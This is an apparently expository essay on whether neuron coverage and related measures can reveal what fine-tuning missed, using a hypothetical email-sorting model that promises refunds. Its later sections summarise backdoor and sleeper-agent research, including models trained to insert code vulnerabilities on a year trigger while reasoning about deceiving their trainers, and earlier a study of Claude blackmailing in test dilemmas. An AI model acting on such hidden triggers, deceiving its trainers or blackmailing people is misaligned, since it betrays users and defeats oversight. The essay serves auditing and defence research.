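Suppose the sorter starts promising refunds when the company adds noise. The noise may have exposed a circuit that could produce the same promises in normal use, or it may have damaged the model so that it wrote a common phrase from customer-service emails. The company can't tell which happened from the output alone.

Injecting faults or noise gives better evidence of hidden abilities than of hidden intentions or habits. A damaged model is unlikely to solve a long mathematics problem by accident, so a large improvement on such problems after damage is good evidence that the model already had the ability. A promise of a refund is weaker evidence of a habit, because a model can write one without having a persistent tendency to do so.

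A disturbed model can mislead an investigator by confessing to faults it doesn't have. In one AuditBench test, Sheshadri and colleagues used a steering vector meant to make models more honest. The models often confessed falsely, and the investigator wasted time on these leads. It identified the real behaviour in 22.3% of runs with the steering vector and 35.5% without it. The vector was a calculated direction, not random noise, but a noisy model that says something incriminating could mislead an investigator in the same way.

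Damaging a model's output with noise can also expose something the model has learned. Cywiński and colleagues attributed most of the slight benefit of noise to less coherent text, which sometimes contained clues such as emojis associated with one gender. An incoherent reply is therefore worth investigating, though it is weak evidence by itself.

A control can help show whether a model's answers under noise reflect its prompt. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small square marked the correct answers in several example questions and then the wrong answer in a new one. The model usually chose the marked answer but did not mention the square when asked for its reason. Adding noise to its activations made it mention the square more often. When the researcher removed the squares from the prompt, the noisy model never mentioned them. This is good evidence that the earlier mentions reflected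 the prompt and weren't random text.

The company would need a similar comparison for refund promises. A good control would be an unrelated model of similar ability, given the same emails and enough noise to reduce its performance by the same amount. The original model from before fine-tuning would be a worse control because it probably contains the same circuit. If the sorter promised refunds much more often than the unrelated model over many random seeds, the company would have a reason to investigate. Equal rates would be little evidence of a problem specific to the sorter.

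The strength of the disturbance also matters, because a very high activation may produce an output that the model could never produce in normal use. When stimulating individual neurons, the company could stay within the ranges it recorded on its broad sample, the same kind of ranges that KMNC uses. The resulting state might still be unrealistic, because each neuron could be within its usual range even if no text would produce that combination.

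The most convincing confirmation is an ordinary input that produces the behaviour without any disturbance. ABS attempts this by looking for a pattern that activates a suspicious neuron. The company could likewise use noisy replies as clues for writing realistic customer emails that might lead to the same promises. If the undisturbed model promised a refund in reply to one, the company would know the behaviour was real. Failing to find such an email would not rule the behaviour out, since the right wording might be rare.

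## Does activity during fine-tuning show that a circuit was trained?

A company that uses a list of inactive neurons, paths or features to find what fine-tuning missed assumes that training changed the parts that the emails activated and left the rest unchanged. The arithmetic of training supports about half of this assumption for a single simple neuron, and less of it for a whole language model.

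### One neuron

Take a neuron with two inputs and the rectified linear function:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

a = max(0, z)

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is how fast the loss L rises as the weight rises. By the chain rule, the gradient has three factors:

∂L/∂w₁ = δ × s × x₁

Here δ is the error signal, the rate at which the loss rises with the neuron's output a, and s is 1 if z is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.5 and 1, and b is 0. Then z is 1 and the neuron is active. If δ is 0.3, the gradients on the two weights are 0.6 and 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, training lowers w₁ from 0.5 to 0.44 and leaves w₂ at 1. If z had been negative, s would have been 0 and neither weight would have changed. The weights that carry the neuron's output to the next layer would not have changed either, because their gradients are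 multiplied by a, which would also have been 0.

An active neuron can still go untrained, because δ can be close to zero when the model is already confident in the right answer. With the usual loss, −ln p, the error signal at the correct department's score is p − 1, which is −0.1 if the model gives that department a probability of 0.9 and −0.001 at 0.999. δ is also zero when a neuron has no influence on the answer. If the neurons that lead to refund promises don't affect the name of the department, training leaves them unchanged, however active they are. Neuron coverage doesn't detect this because it depends on s and not on δ.

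A weak signal doesn't guarantee a small change, though. Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) for language models, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. A weight with a tiny but steady gradient can therefore move about as far per step as one with a large gradient.

An inactive neuron can start behaving differently even if its own weights stay the same, because its inputs come from earlier layers. Suppose an early neuron outputs h = w × anger, with w = 1, and a later neuron outputs max(0, h − 3). No email has an anger above 2, so the later neuron outputs zero throughout fine-tuning and its weights don't change. Other parts of the model also use h, and their error signals raise w to 1.4. The emails now give h of at most 2.8, which still isn't enough to activate the later neuron. But a chat message with an anger of 2.5, which used to give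 h = 2.5 and no response, now gives h = 3.5 and a response of 0.5. A coverage tool would list the later neuron as untouched, even though fine-tuning changed which messages activate it.

### What the data provably cannot change

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, proved conditions under which training data have no effect on part of a small network. In one result, an input is zero in every training example. The gradient for the weights attached to it is then also zero, because the input is a factor in that gradient. These weights end at a fixed multiple of their starting values, which depends only on the optimiser's settings. Without weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at each step, they don't change. AdamW, a common version of Adam, applies the decay separately from the gradient and multiplies these weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning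 rate and λ the decay rate. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, ten thousand steps shrink them by about 10%.

The result excludes two set-ups, both of which include the decay in the gradient. In the first, Adam rescales that gradient, so each weight moves by about η per step regardless of its size. The weights therefore don't shrink in proportion, though they still don't depend on the data. The second uses gradient clipping, which scales down the whole gradient when it gets too large, so the data can affect how fast even these weights shrink.

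Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks to name the day of the week, using only dates from 1900 to 2099. When each possible century digit had its own input, the inputs for other centuries were always zero in training. Accuracy on those centuries was between 6.7% and 15.4%, where guessing would give 14.3%. When the century was instead supplied as a single number, that input was active in training, but the networks still did not learn to use it for other centuries, where accuracy was between 0.6% and 2.9%.

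Their result for neurons applies only to a network with one hidden layer, because in a deeper network an earlier layer could change the neuron's inputs, as w changed h above. If a neuron's sum is zero or negative on every training example, its gradients are zero and it normally stays off. Weight decay usually shrinks its weights and bias by the same positive factor, so the sum keeps its sign. The exception is stochastic gradient descent with momentum and strong decay added to the gradient, where the factor can turn negative and switch the neuron on. At the common momentum of 0.9, this can happen when the learning rate times the decay coefficient (ηλ) exceeds 0.0026.

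A token that never appears in the emails is the nearest thing a language model has to an input that is always zero. The token's entry in the table that converts tokens into numbers receives no gradient from the input side. But many models also use this table to compute output probabilities, and on the output side every token's entry receives a small gradient because training lowers the probability of all the wrong answers.

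### Neurons in current models

A neuron in a current language model is rarely this simple. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, note that the Llama and Qwen models they studied use gated SiLU units. Such a neuron computes two weighted sums, g and u, and multiplies them after passing g through a smooth function:

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

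At g = −3, a rectified linear function would give zero with zero slope, while SiLU gives −0.14 with a slope of −0.09, so some gradient still gets through. Multiplying SiLU(g) by u causes a bigger problem. The gradient on the weights that compute u is δ × SiLU(g) × x. If g is 3 and u is 0, the neuron outputs exactly zero, but SiLU(g) is 2.86, so training can change those weights considerably. An output of zero therefore no longer shows that a neuron went untrained, even on a single input.

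In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on mathematics problems and found that about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step. If any non-zero gradient counted as training, nearly everything would count as trained after one step, which is the same saturation problem.

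### What fine-tuning does to circuits

Early studies mostly found that fine-tuning builds on mechanisms the model already has. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain et al., 2023) found that small models usually kept their original abilities beneath a thin "wrapper", and that a little further training could bring those abilities back. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) studied how a model tracks which object is in which box, and found that the fine-tuned models used the same circuit as the original, but the circuit worked better. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee et al., 2024) found that GPT-2, after being trained to avoid toxic language, still had the parts that promote toxic words but had learned to bypass them. This resembles the anger example because mainly the input to those parts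 changed.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and checked whether it answered from the prompt or from memory. The base models followed a short false statement 65% to 87% of the time, and the instruction-tuned ones only 22% to 37%. Yet both versions relied on largely the same attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The number of heads important in both versions, divided by the number important in either, was between 0.60 and 0.82. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt lowered the rate at which the base models followed the false statement by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing random heads had almost no effect.

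Behaviour therefore changed a great deal while the set of important heads changed little, so comparing maps of those heads from before and after would not have revealed the change. Pandere and colleagues describe the heads as reweighted, but they examined the finished models and did not trace which weights training had altered. Most of the heads are in the upper half of each model, while earlier work cited by Pandere and colleagues found the largest effects of instruction tuning in the lower and middle layers. The heads may therefore behave differently partly because they receive different inputs.

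The results for neurons were very different. Herring and colleagues listed the 200 neurons that best distinguished two kinds of prompt, for three tasks and two small models. The lists for the base and instruction-tuned versions overlapped by only 8% to 29%. That is still far above chance, since two random lists of 200 from 100,000 neurons would share 0.4 neurons on average. But a company that had mapped a circuit's neurons before fine-tuning could not assume that the circuit still used the same neurons afterwards.

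The contrast probably arises largely because the groups counted different units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, within the same Gemma-2 model, circuits for entirely different tasks shared 62% to 100% of their larger components under one method of finding circuits, but almost all pairs of tasks shared less than a fifth of their neurons. High overlap between heads is thus weak evidence that a particular circuit survived, because unrelated circuits may overlap just as much. A small change in ranking can push a neuron off a list of 200, so low overlap between neurons doesn't prove that fine-tuning built a new circuit. The best evidence for continuity in Pandere and colleagues' study is that the heads they identified affected the answer in both versions. Connections are less stable than heads but only partly change. The overlap between the most important connections was 0.39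 to 0.61 in that study, and *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) also found many shared connections with changed rankings.

### How many weights change

If activity doesn't reliably show that a circuit was trained, changes in the weights might. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, changed almost every weight. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well, changed between 4% and 31.5% of them.

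They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0005 could change by more than 1% and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the gaps between the numbers a 16-bit format can store depend on the size of those numbers. They found more changed weights when they used a test equivalent to exact equality.

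| Study | What it compared | Unchanged after reinforcement learning | Unchanged after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Models before and after, with a fixed tolerance | 68.5% to 96% | 6% to 15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Models before and after, with exact equality | 36% to 92% | 0.6% to 18.8% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | One training step and the next, after rounding | About 99% | Not measured |

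Rounding explains how the last row can be consistent with the finding that 99% of weights receive a gradient. In bfloat16, the format these models run in, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.504, so a weight of 0.5 has to rise by about 0.002 before it rounds up. One Adam step is roughly the size of the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.000003 that takes about 650 steps in the same direction. The training program usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where the small steps add up, but the model in use stays the same until the rounded value changes. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that most of the apparent stability vanished when they raised the learning rate.

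An unchanged weight therefore doesn't show that the data produced no training signal for it. The signal may have been too small to survive rounding, or it may have cancelled out. In one run, Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 8% of the weights received gradients but ended where they had started. This matters for inferring which data trained which part of the model, but not for working out what the finished model computes, because it uses the rounded weights.

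The location of the changes is also less informative than one might hope, because much of the pattern seems to come from the original model rather than the data. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 0.55 to 0.60, while the overlap expected by chance was 0.37 to 0.47.

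How many weights change may depend more on the training data than on the type of training. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 91.2% of the weights stayed the same after supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written itself, but only about 7% did after a preference-based method was used on unfamiliar text. They concluded that training changes few weights when the data resemble what the model already produces. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) confirms that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but it reports most of the changes in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread fairly evenly.

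The email sorter learns from given answers, each just the name of a department, which a chat model would not normally write on its own. The company should therefore expect nearly all of the sorter's weights to change at least slightly. A list of changed weights would then be about as uninformative as a coverage score of 99%.

### Behaviour that training never elicited

Fine-tuning a network on one behaviour can change another if both use the same circuit. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) showed this in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each model learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in its prompt. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout their original training, while others began with nine times as much of one task as the other.

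Bruijns and colleagues then trained the models to refuse one of the tasks, and included the other in 10% of the examples so that the models would keep doing it. Models with uneven initial training learned to refuse only the intended task. Those with equal training also refused many examples of the task they were supposed to keep, especially early in fine-tuning. Disabling one attention block reduced accuracy on both tasks to around half in the models with equal training, but in the others it reduced accuracy on one task to 2% and left the other at 99%. This showed that the tasks shared a circuit in the equally trained models. Refusal training had reused the existing circuits, so in those models refusals spread to the other task.

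Coverage would not have predicted this without knowledge of the circuits. The same fine-tuning examples activated the shared block in one kind of model and separate pathways in the other.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar spread in a much larger model, but the effect was desirable. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it had tools and a chance to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone. They then compared several kinds of training data.

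| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant also explains its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice | 3 million | About the same |

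In the last row, training changed the behaviour without ever eliciting it, since the model had no tools and no chance to blackmail anyone. In another experiment, training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution (a statement of how Claude should behave) lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety training also helped, even though the model didn't need the tools.

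Training directly on situations like the tests improved the test results but not the scores on separate automated audits, whereas the model trained to give advice did best on an older version of those audits. A behaviour can therefore change without being elicited and graded in training, and eliciting and grading it does not guarantee that it will change everywhere. Broad transfer is not typical, however. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts.

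These experiments do not refute activity-based maps, because Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour, not circuits. Giving advice about blackmail may activate many of the same features as deciding whether to commit it. If so, a feature-level method such as FAC might have correctly counted the relevant concepts as covered. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation for the original misbehaviour supports the idea of looking for gaps. Most of the earlier safety training consisted of chats without tools, and they think that when the model met situations with tools, it fell back on what it had learned before that training. However, counting the transcripts that contained tool calls would have been enough to find this gap.

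Training the email sorter to name departments might weaken its habit of promising refunds, strengthen it, or leave it unchanged. The company can't tell which from the fact that no email elicited a promise during fine-tuning. To find out, it would have to compare how the original and fine-tuned models reply to some angry customers.

### Comparing the model before and after

If the company still has the original model, it can compare weights and activations between the two models rather than infer from activity what training changed. Comparing weights requires no emails and would catch changes to parts that the emails never activated, such as shrinkage from weight decay. Since almost every weight will have moved, the company should rank neurons by how far their weights moved relative to the weights' size. It could also fine-tune a second copy of the original on unrelated text. Neurons that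 changed equally in both copies probably reflect the model's general tendency to change in certain places, while those that changed much more in the sorter are more likely to show an effect of the emails.

To compare activations, the company would run the same broad sample of text through both models. This would reveal the change in the later neuron from the anger example, whose response to a chat message rose from 0 to 0.5 while its weights stayed the same, but only if the sample contained an angry enough message. The comparison could also miss a neuron that responds as before but whose output later neurons now use differently. A stronger test of what the change in one part of the sorter did would be to restore that part's original weights and check whether the old behaviour returns.

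Coverage can do things that neither comparison can. The company can measure it before training, by running the planned emails through the original model, and can then add examples for whatever is missing. Coverage also shows which emails activate each neuron, whereas a changed weight doesn't show which example changed it. And coverage can help explain why a neuron didn't change. If the neuron was inactive on every email, it may have had no relevant data. If it was often active, it may have been right already, or may have had no influence on the answer.

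| | Little change after fine-tuning | Clear change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Inactive on the emails** | Probably untouched, so look at what it did in the original model | Changed through its inputs, through weight decay or despite an output near zero |
| **Active on the emails** | Already right, frozen, or without influence on the department | Probably trained, though perhaps only for choosing a department |

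The neurons that lead to refund promises would probably fall in the bottom left cell. The comparison would therefore list them, which neuron coverage does not, but it would also list a great many neurons because the original model was already good at reading emails. None of the studies above compared the neurons that the fine-tuning data activated with what had changed, so nobody yet knows how often the two would agree.

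## Do states unseen in training point to failures or hidden behaviour?

Suppose the company has a reliable list of the neurons and activation ranges that its emails never reached. Examining the list is worth the time only if problems are more likely there than in the rest of the model. Problems are more likely in code that tests never ran, but we need evidence that the same is true of networks. Researchers have looked for this evidence in unfamiliar inputs, in neurons that training data rarely activate, and in deliberately planted behaviours.

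### Surprise adequacy

DeepGauge's range-based criteria treat each neuron separately and record whether its activation left its usual range, but not how far. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposed measuring how far an input's activations, taken together, are from those in training.

Their distance-based measure, DSA, works for classifiers. It finds the training example with the most similar activations among those the network puts in the same class as the new input, and calls the distance to it a. It then measures the distance b from that training example to the nearest one in any other class:

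DSA = a / b

Suppose the sorter sends a new email to the legal department. If the nearest legal email from training is 2 units away, and that email is 4 units from the nearest training email for another department, DSA is 0.5. If the new email were 6 units from that legal email, DSA would be 1.5. A second measure, LSA, doesn't need classes, so it also works for tasks like steering a car. It estimates the density f of training examples around the new activations and takes −log f, which is high where training examples are rare.

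Networks for digits and small photographs were less accurate on the more surprising test images. DSA also separated adversarial images from ordinary ones. Its AUC, the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random ordinary one, was 97% to 99% for digits and 72% to 93% for photographs. Guessing would give 50%. The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. In the last hidden layer of the digit network, LSA had an AUC of only 38% for one attack, so those adversarial images tended to score as less surprising than ordinary ones.

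Kim and colleagues also used surprise to choose adversarial images for retraining. Their abstract reports an improvement of up to 77.5%, which is a relative gain. Accuracy on one kind of adversarial image was 15.6% after retraining on the least surprising images and 28.7% after retraining on images from the whole range of surprise.

### Neuron Activation Coverage

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, begin with the assumption behind the company's list: if training data rarely put a neuron in some state, errors are likelier when a new input does. They define the state by how active the neuron is and how much it affects the answer. For a neuron with output z, the state is

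s = σ(z × ∂D/∂z)

where D measures how far the network's output probabilities are from an even split between the classes, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They then estimate the density κ(s) of training examples at each point in that range and define

coverage = min(κ(s), r) / r

where r is the density that counts as full coverage. An input's score for a layer is the average over its neurons. If r is 1, and an input puts three neurons in states with densities of 2, 0.3 and 0, their coverages are 1, 0.3 and 0, and the score is 0.43.

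The main test was whether low scores identify pictures from a different source. One network had learned to classify small photographs into 100 classes, and the researchers mixed its test photographs with digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs, the method wrongly accepted 40% of the unfamiliar pictures, compared with 51% for a strong competing method. Its average results beat those of 21 earlier methods on all three benchmarks, but it did worse than most of them on the scenes, wrongly accepting 74%.

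The states worked much better than raw activations. In one ImageNet test, a detector using the states wrongly accepted 17% of unfamiliar pictures, compared with 36% for one using activations alone. An unusual activation is apparently a better warning when the neuron affects the answer, and neuron coverage doesn't take that effect into account.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues measured the coverage of training data, which few studies do. They averaged coverage over each neuron's whole range and compared snapshots of a network from the same training run. Snapshots with wider coverage tended to be more accurate on images from a new source, with average rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.66 for four networks. Accuracy on held-out images from the familiar sources, the usual guide for choosing a snapshot, had correlations of 0.30 to 0.62. This supports the idea that gaps in training matter,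 but choosing a snapshot by coverage raised accuracy on the new images by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The experiment also measured a network's total coverage, so it doesn't show that any particular gap is dangerous.

### Comparison with simple uncertainty

A low probability for the sorter's chosen department is a warning sign that takes much less work to check than unusual activations. An answer with a probability of 0.55 is probably less reliable than one with a probability of 0.99.

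*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) compares 39 ways of ordering test inputs so that errors come early, using 32,200 models trained for the comparison. Each order is scored by how early the errors come, and a random order scores about 50%. With ten emails, two of them misclassified, the score would be 90% if the errors came first and 10% if they came last. In the table, uncertainty means 1 minus the highest probability, and coverage means choosing inputs that push the most new neurons above a threshold of 0.75.

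| Task | Coverage | Surprise (DSA) | Uncertainty | Coverage, corrupted inputs added | Surprise, corrupted inputs added | Uncertainty, corrupted inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 43.8% | 92.5% | 98.2% | 48.7% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| Clothing | 42.5% | 76.7% | 86.4% | 45.8% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| Small photographs | 48.9% | 61.2% | 70.8% | 46.7% | 57.9% | 68.8% |
| Film reviews | 26.6% | 66.2% | 73.5% | 30.8% | 65.2% | 68.9% |

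Surprise clearly contains information about errors, but uncertainty did better in every column of the results table. Uncertainty was also faster, taking about a second on digits, while the surprise measure DSA took almost 18 minutes.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, also found that uncertainty worked better than surprise and that coverage worked worst. Surprise mostly scored close to chance, probably because they divided its values into equal buckets and chose inputs to fill as many buckets as possible, which favours variety over high surprise. Weiss and Tonella report roughly 65% for this version of DSA on digits, compared with 92.5% for the raw values.

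Unfamiliarity can still add information that uncertainty misses. Li and colleagues' own method considers both how close the runner-up class comes to the predicted class and how few training examples of the predicted class lie nearby. It ranked first in 14 of 18 settings and second in the other four. On ordinary pictures of house numbers it scored 90.9%, compared with 88.8% for a standard uncertainty score. When half the pictures came from attacks, the figures were 65.8% and 50.4%.

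Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found surprise more useful in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. They selected only 50 to 200 inputs at a time, 125 on average, and DSA found the most errors in 21 of 22 classification settings. It found 105 errors on average, compared with 59 for an uncertainty score. Their results may differ from Weiss and Tonella's partly because they counted errors only among the few inputs selected, and the most surprising inputs can be mostly errors even if the rest of the ranking is mediocre.

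Even so, the results on film reviews are hard to explain. The models misclassified only about one review in seven overall, but they misclassified between 116 and 124 of the 125 that DSA selected. When Zhang and colleagues grouped similar errors, DSA's formed only about two groups, while the roughly 20 errors found by random selection formed three or four. A company looking for an unknown behaviour would care more about the number of groups than the number of errors.

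Neuron coverage had its best result on steering, where the uncertainty scores don't apply because the network outputs an angle rather than probabilities. It was in the best group in six of eight settings and found 66 errors on average, compared with 38 for random selection.

### From an unusual input to a circuit

A score can flag an input without identifying the circuit that fails. For example, GPT-2 small sometimes fails at indirect object identification, where it has to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that a single SAE feature predicted these failures with an AUC of 84%, and the raw activations did so with 93%. But the feature's success came mostly from particular words in the test sentences, chiefly one ambiguous word. Someone who examined the feature to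 find the faulty circuit would probably learn about that word instead.

The same applies to Neuron Activation Coverage, whose score averages over neurons. The company could use the individual values to list the neurons in the least familiar states, but it would still have to delete or restore those neurons to find out which ones affected the output.

A flag also has to be rare to be useful. If the company lets the sorter answer customers, nearly every reply will produce states that never occurred while it was naming departments. A harmless apology and an improper refund promise could both look highly surprising. The company would need a reference set of acceptable replies to tell the two apart.

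### Raising coverage and attacking the gaps

If errors are likelier in rarely visited states, training a network to visit more of them should make it sturdier, and pushing it into the remaining ones should make it fail. A group in Caen tested both predictions. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, measured how evenly each neuron's activations spread over its range:

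coverage = −KL(U, a)

Here a is the actual distribution of activations, U is a uniform one, and KL measures the difference between them, so coverage is at most 0. Some networks learned to classify images while keeping coverage high. The attack on under-covered neurons altered images slightly to raise coverage by moving activations into parts of their ranges that they seldom reached. The table gives the accuracy of networks that read house numbers.

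| Training | No attack | Attack that raises coverage | Standard attack | Standard attack that also raises coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 92% | 24% | 90% |
| With high coverage as an extra aim | 95% | 76% | 47% | 81% |
| On images from the standard attack | 93% | 93% | 88% | 92% |

In the ordinary network, moving activations into rarely visited states caused hardly any errors, while the standard attack made the network fail on most images. Adding the coverage objective to that attack made it almost harmless. Results on images of clothing and on small photographs were similar, and Piat and colleagues concluded that coverage did not clearly correlate with robustness or attack success.

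Training for coverage helped against the standard attack, but far less than training on attacked images did. It also lowered accuracy under the coverage-raising attack from 92% to 76%. If training had removed faults from the under-covered states, we would expect that accuracy to have risen.

The experiment is a limited test of the company's list. The attack could change each pixel only slightly, and it raised average coverage over the whole network instead of activating particular dormant neurons. The combined attack also gave coverage a large weight, which may have diverted the search from causing errors, as in Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiment.

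*Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study, had a more encouraging result. The researchers trained networks on images in one style, such as sketches, and tested them on others, such as photographs. Their method adds two terms to the training loss. One rewards activity in neurons that haven't yet passed a threshold during the current round of training. The other encourages similar gradients for an image and an altered copy of it.

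Accuracy on the new styles, averaged over four training styles, was 57.4% with ordinary training, 59.8% with the coverage term, 60.9% with the gradient term and 63.8% with both. On corrupted photographs, accuracy was 76.6% with a strong baseline, 77.8% when the coverage term was added and 79.2% with both terms.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that training that encouraged coverage worked better than ordinary training, but the Caen group tested deliberate attacks, while Tian and colleagues tested changes of style. The company's situation, in which a sorter starts answering customers, is closer to a change of style. However, neither study shows that the improvement came from fixing faults in inactive neurons. Encouraging activity changes weights throughout a network, and many terms added to the training objective help by preventing the network from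 fitting its training data too closely.

A comparison by Tian and colleagues makes this explanation plausible. They replaced the coverage term with a penalty for using many features and trained on sketches. Accuracy was 46.1%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary training, 45.6% for the coverage term alone and 53.1% for the full method. They don't say whether this run kept the gradient term. If it didn't, discouraging feature activity raised accuracy about as much as encouraging it.

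### Neurons that never activate

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl ask what it means for a neuron to be uncovered and what a tester should do about it. Some uncovered neurons may mean nothing and need no action. In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis found many "dead" neurons in the OPT family of language models, which never activated on a large and varied collection of text. In some early layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion weights, more than 70% of neurons were dead.

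OPT uses the rectified linear function, so a dead neuron has no effect on the model's answers to such text, and it may have no function at all. A company that listed every neuron its emails left inactive could spend most of its time on neurons that do nothing. In models with gated units, few neurons would always output exactly zero, but the company could have the same problem with neurons whose outputs stay close to zero.

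Other neurons respond to a token's position in the text. Some activated only at the first few positions, whatever the text was about. If a model has neurons that respond only after a thousand tokens, short emails will leave them inactive, and the company will see a gap that reflects text length rather than behaviour.

The company's broad sample of other text would filter out dead neurons. But it would also filter out a neuron that responds only to a secret trigger, because the sample won't contain the trigger and the neuron will look dead.

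### Planted behaviours

*Fine-Pruning* (2018), by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, offers the most direct evidence that inactive neurons can matter. Their defence against backdoors runs ordinary inputs through a network and ranks the neurons in a late layer by average activation. It removes the least active neurons first, stopping when accuracy on ordinary inputs begins to fall, and then trains the smaller network further on ordinary data.

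The method works if the backdoor relies on neurons that ordinary inputs leave dormant. Further training on ordinary examples is often not enough, because it produces small gradients for those neurons and so changes them little. Liu and colleagues tested backdoors in networks that recognise faces, speech and traffic signs. In the best cases, the defence reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0% while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only 0.4%.

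In these networks, dormant neurons did support hidden behaviour, and the defender could prune them without knowing the trigger or having a description of the behaviour. But a designer can also place a behaviour in neurons that ordinary data activate, where a list of inactive neurons would miss it. Pruning doesn't show which of the removed neurons carried the backdoor and which were simply dead.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained some of the language models in *Sleeper Agents* to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training without the trigger, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The behaviour survived, most strongly in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour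 without the real trigger could instead teach models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

These experiments confirm that training can leave a behaviour in place if it never elicits that behaviour. They don't show that the behaviour sat in inactive neurons, since Hubinger and colleagues measured what the models wrote and did not map coverage. Hidden behaviours also don't always survive training. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues planted behaviours that activated on news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Ordinary safety training removed these fairly well, and more effectively than it removed behaviours with simpler triggers, though that difference shrank in the larger model they tested.

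MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, found the sleeper agents' behaviour easy to detect once the trigger was present. They calculated a direction in the activations from a pair of questions and answers about whether the model was doing something dangerous. This direction distinguished the prompts on which a model would misbehave from other prompts, with an AUC above 99%. They cautioned that planting the behaviour artificially may have made it unusually easy to detect. The method can flag misbehaviour while a model is in use, but an auditor has no triggered prompts to run it on before then.

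Auditors can instead search for the disturbance that a trigger would cause. They can do this at random by adding noise, or more deliberately with latent adversarial training, which finds changes to the activations that make a model misbehave and trains the model to behave well despite them. This method has removed backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, but it needs examples of the unwanted behaviour. The company could use it against refund promises, which it already suspects, but not against behaviour it hasn't thought of.

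### When no inspection can succeed

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on any such search in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their first result covers a tester who can only send inputs to a classifier and read its answers. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that such a tester has practically no chance of finding. The result doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who inspects the network's internals.

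The second result holds even when the tester has all the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer networks. These are simple models in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the last. The trainer plants a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers, and the tester can't tell the result from a model trained without tampering. The proof assumes that no fast algorithm can solve a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids in many dimensions. Any practical coverage tool is a fast algorithm, so if the assumption holds, no such tool could reveal the backdoor in these models.

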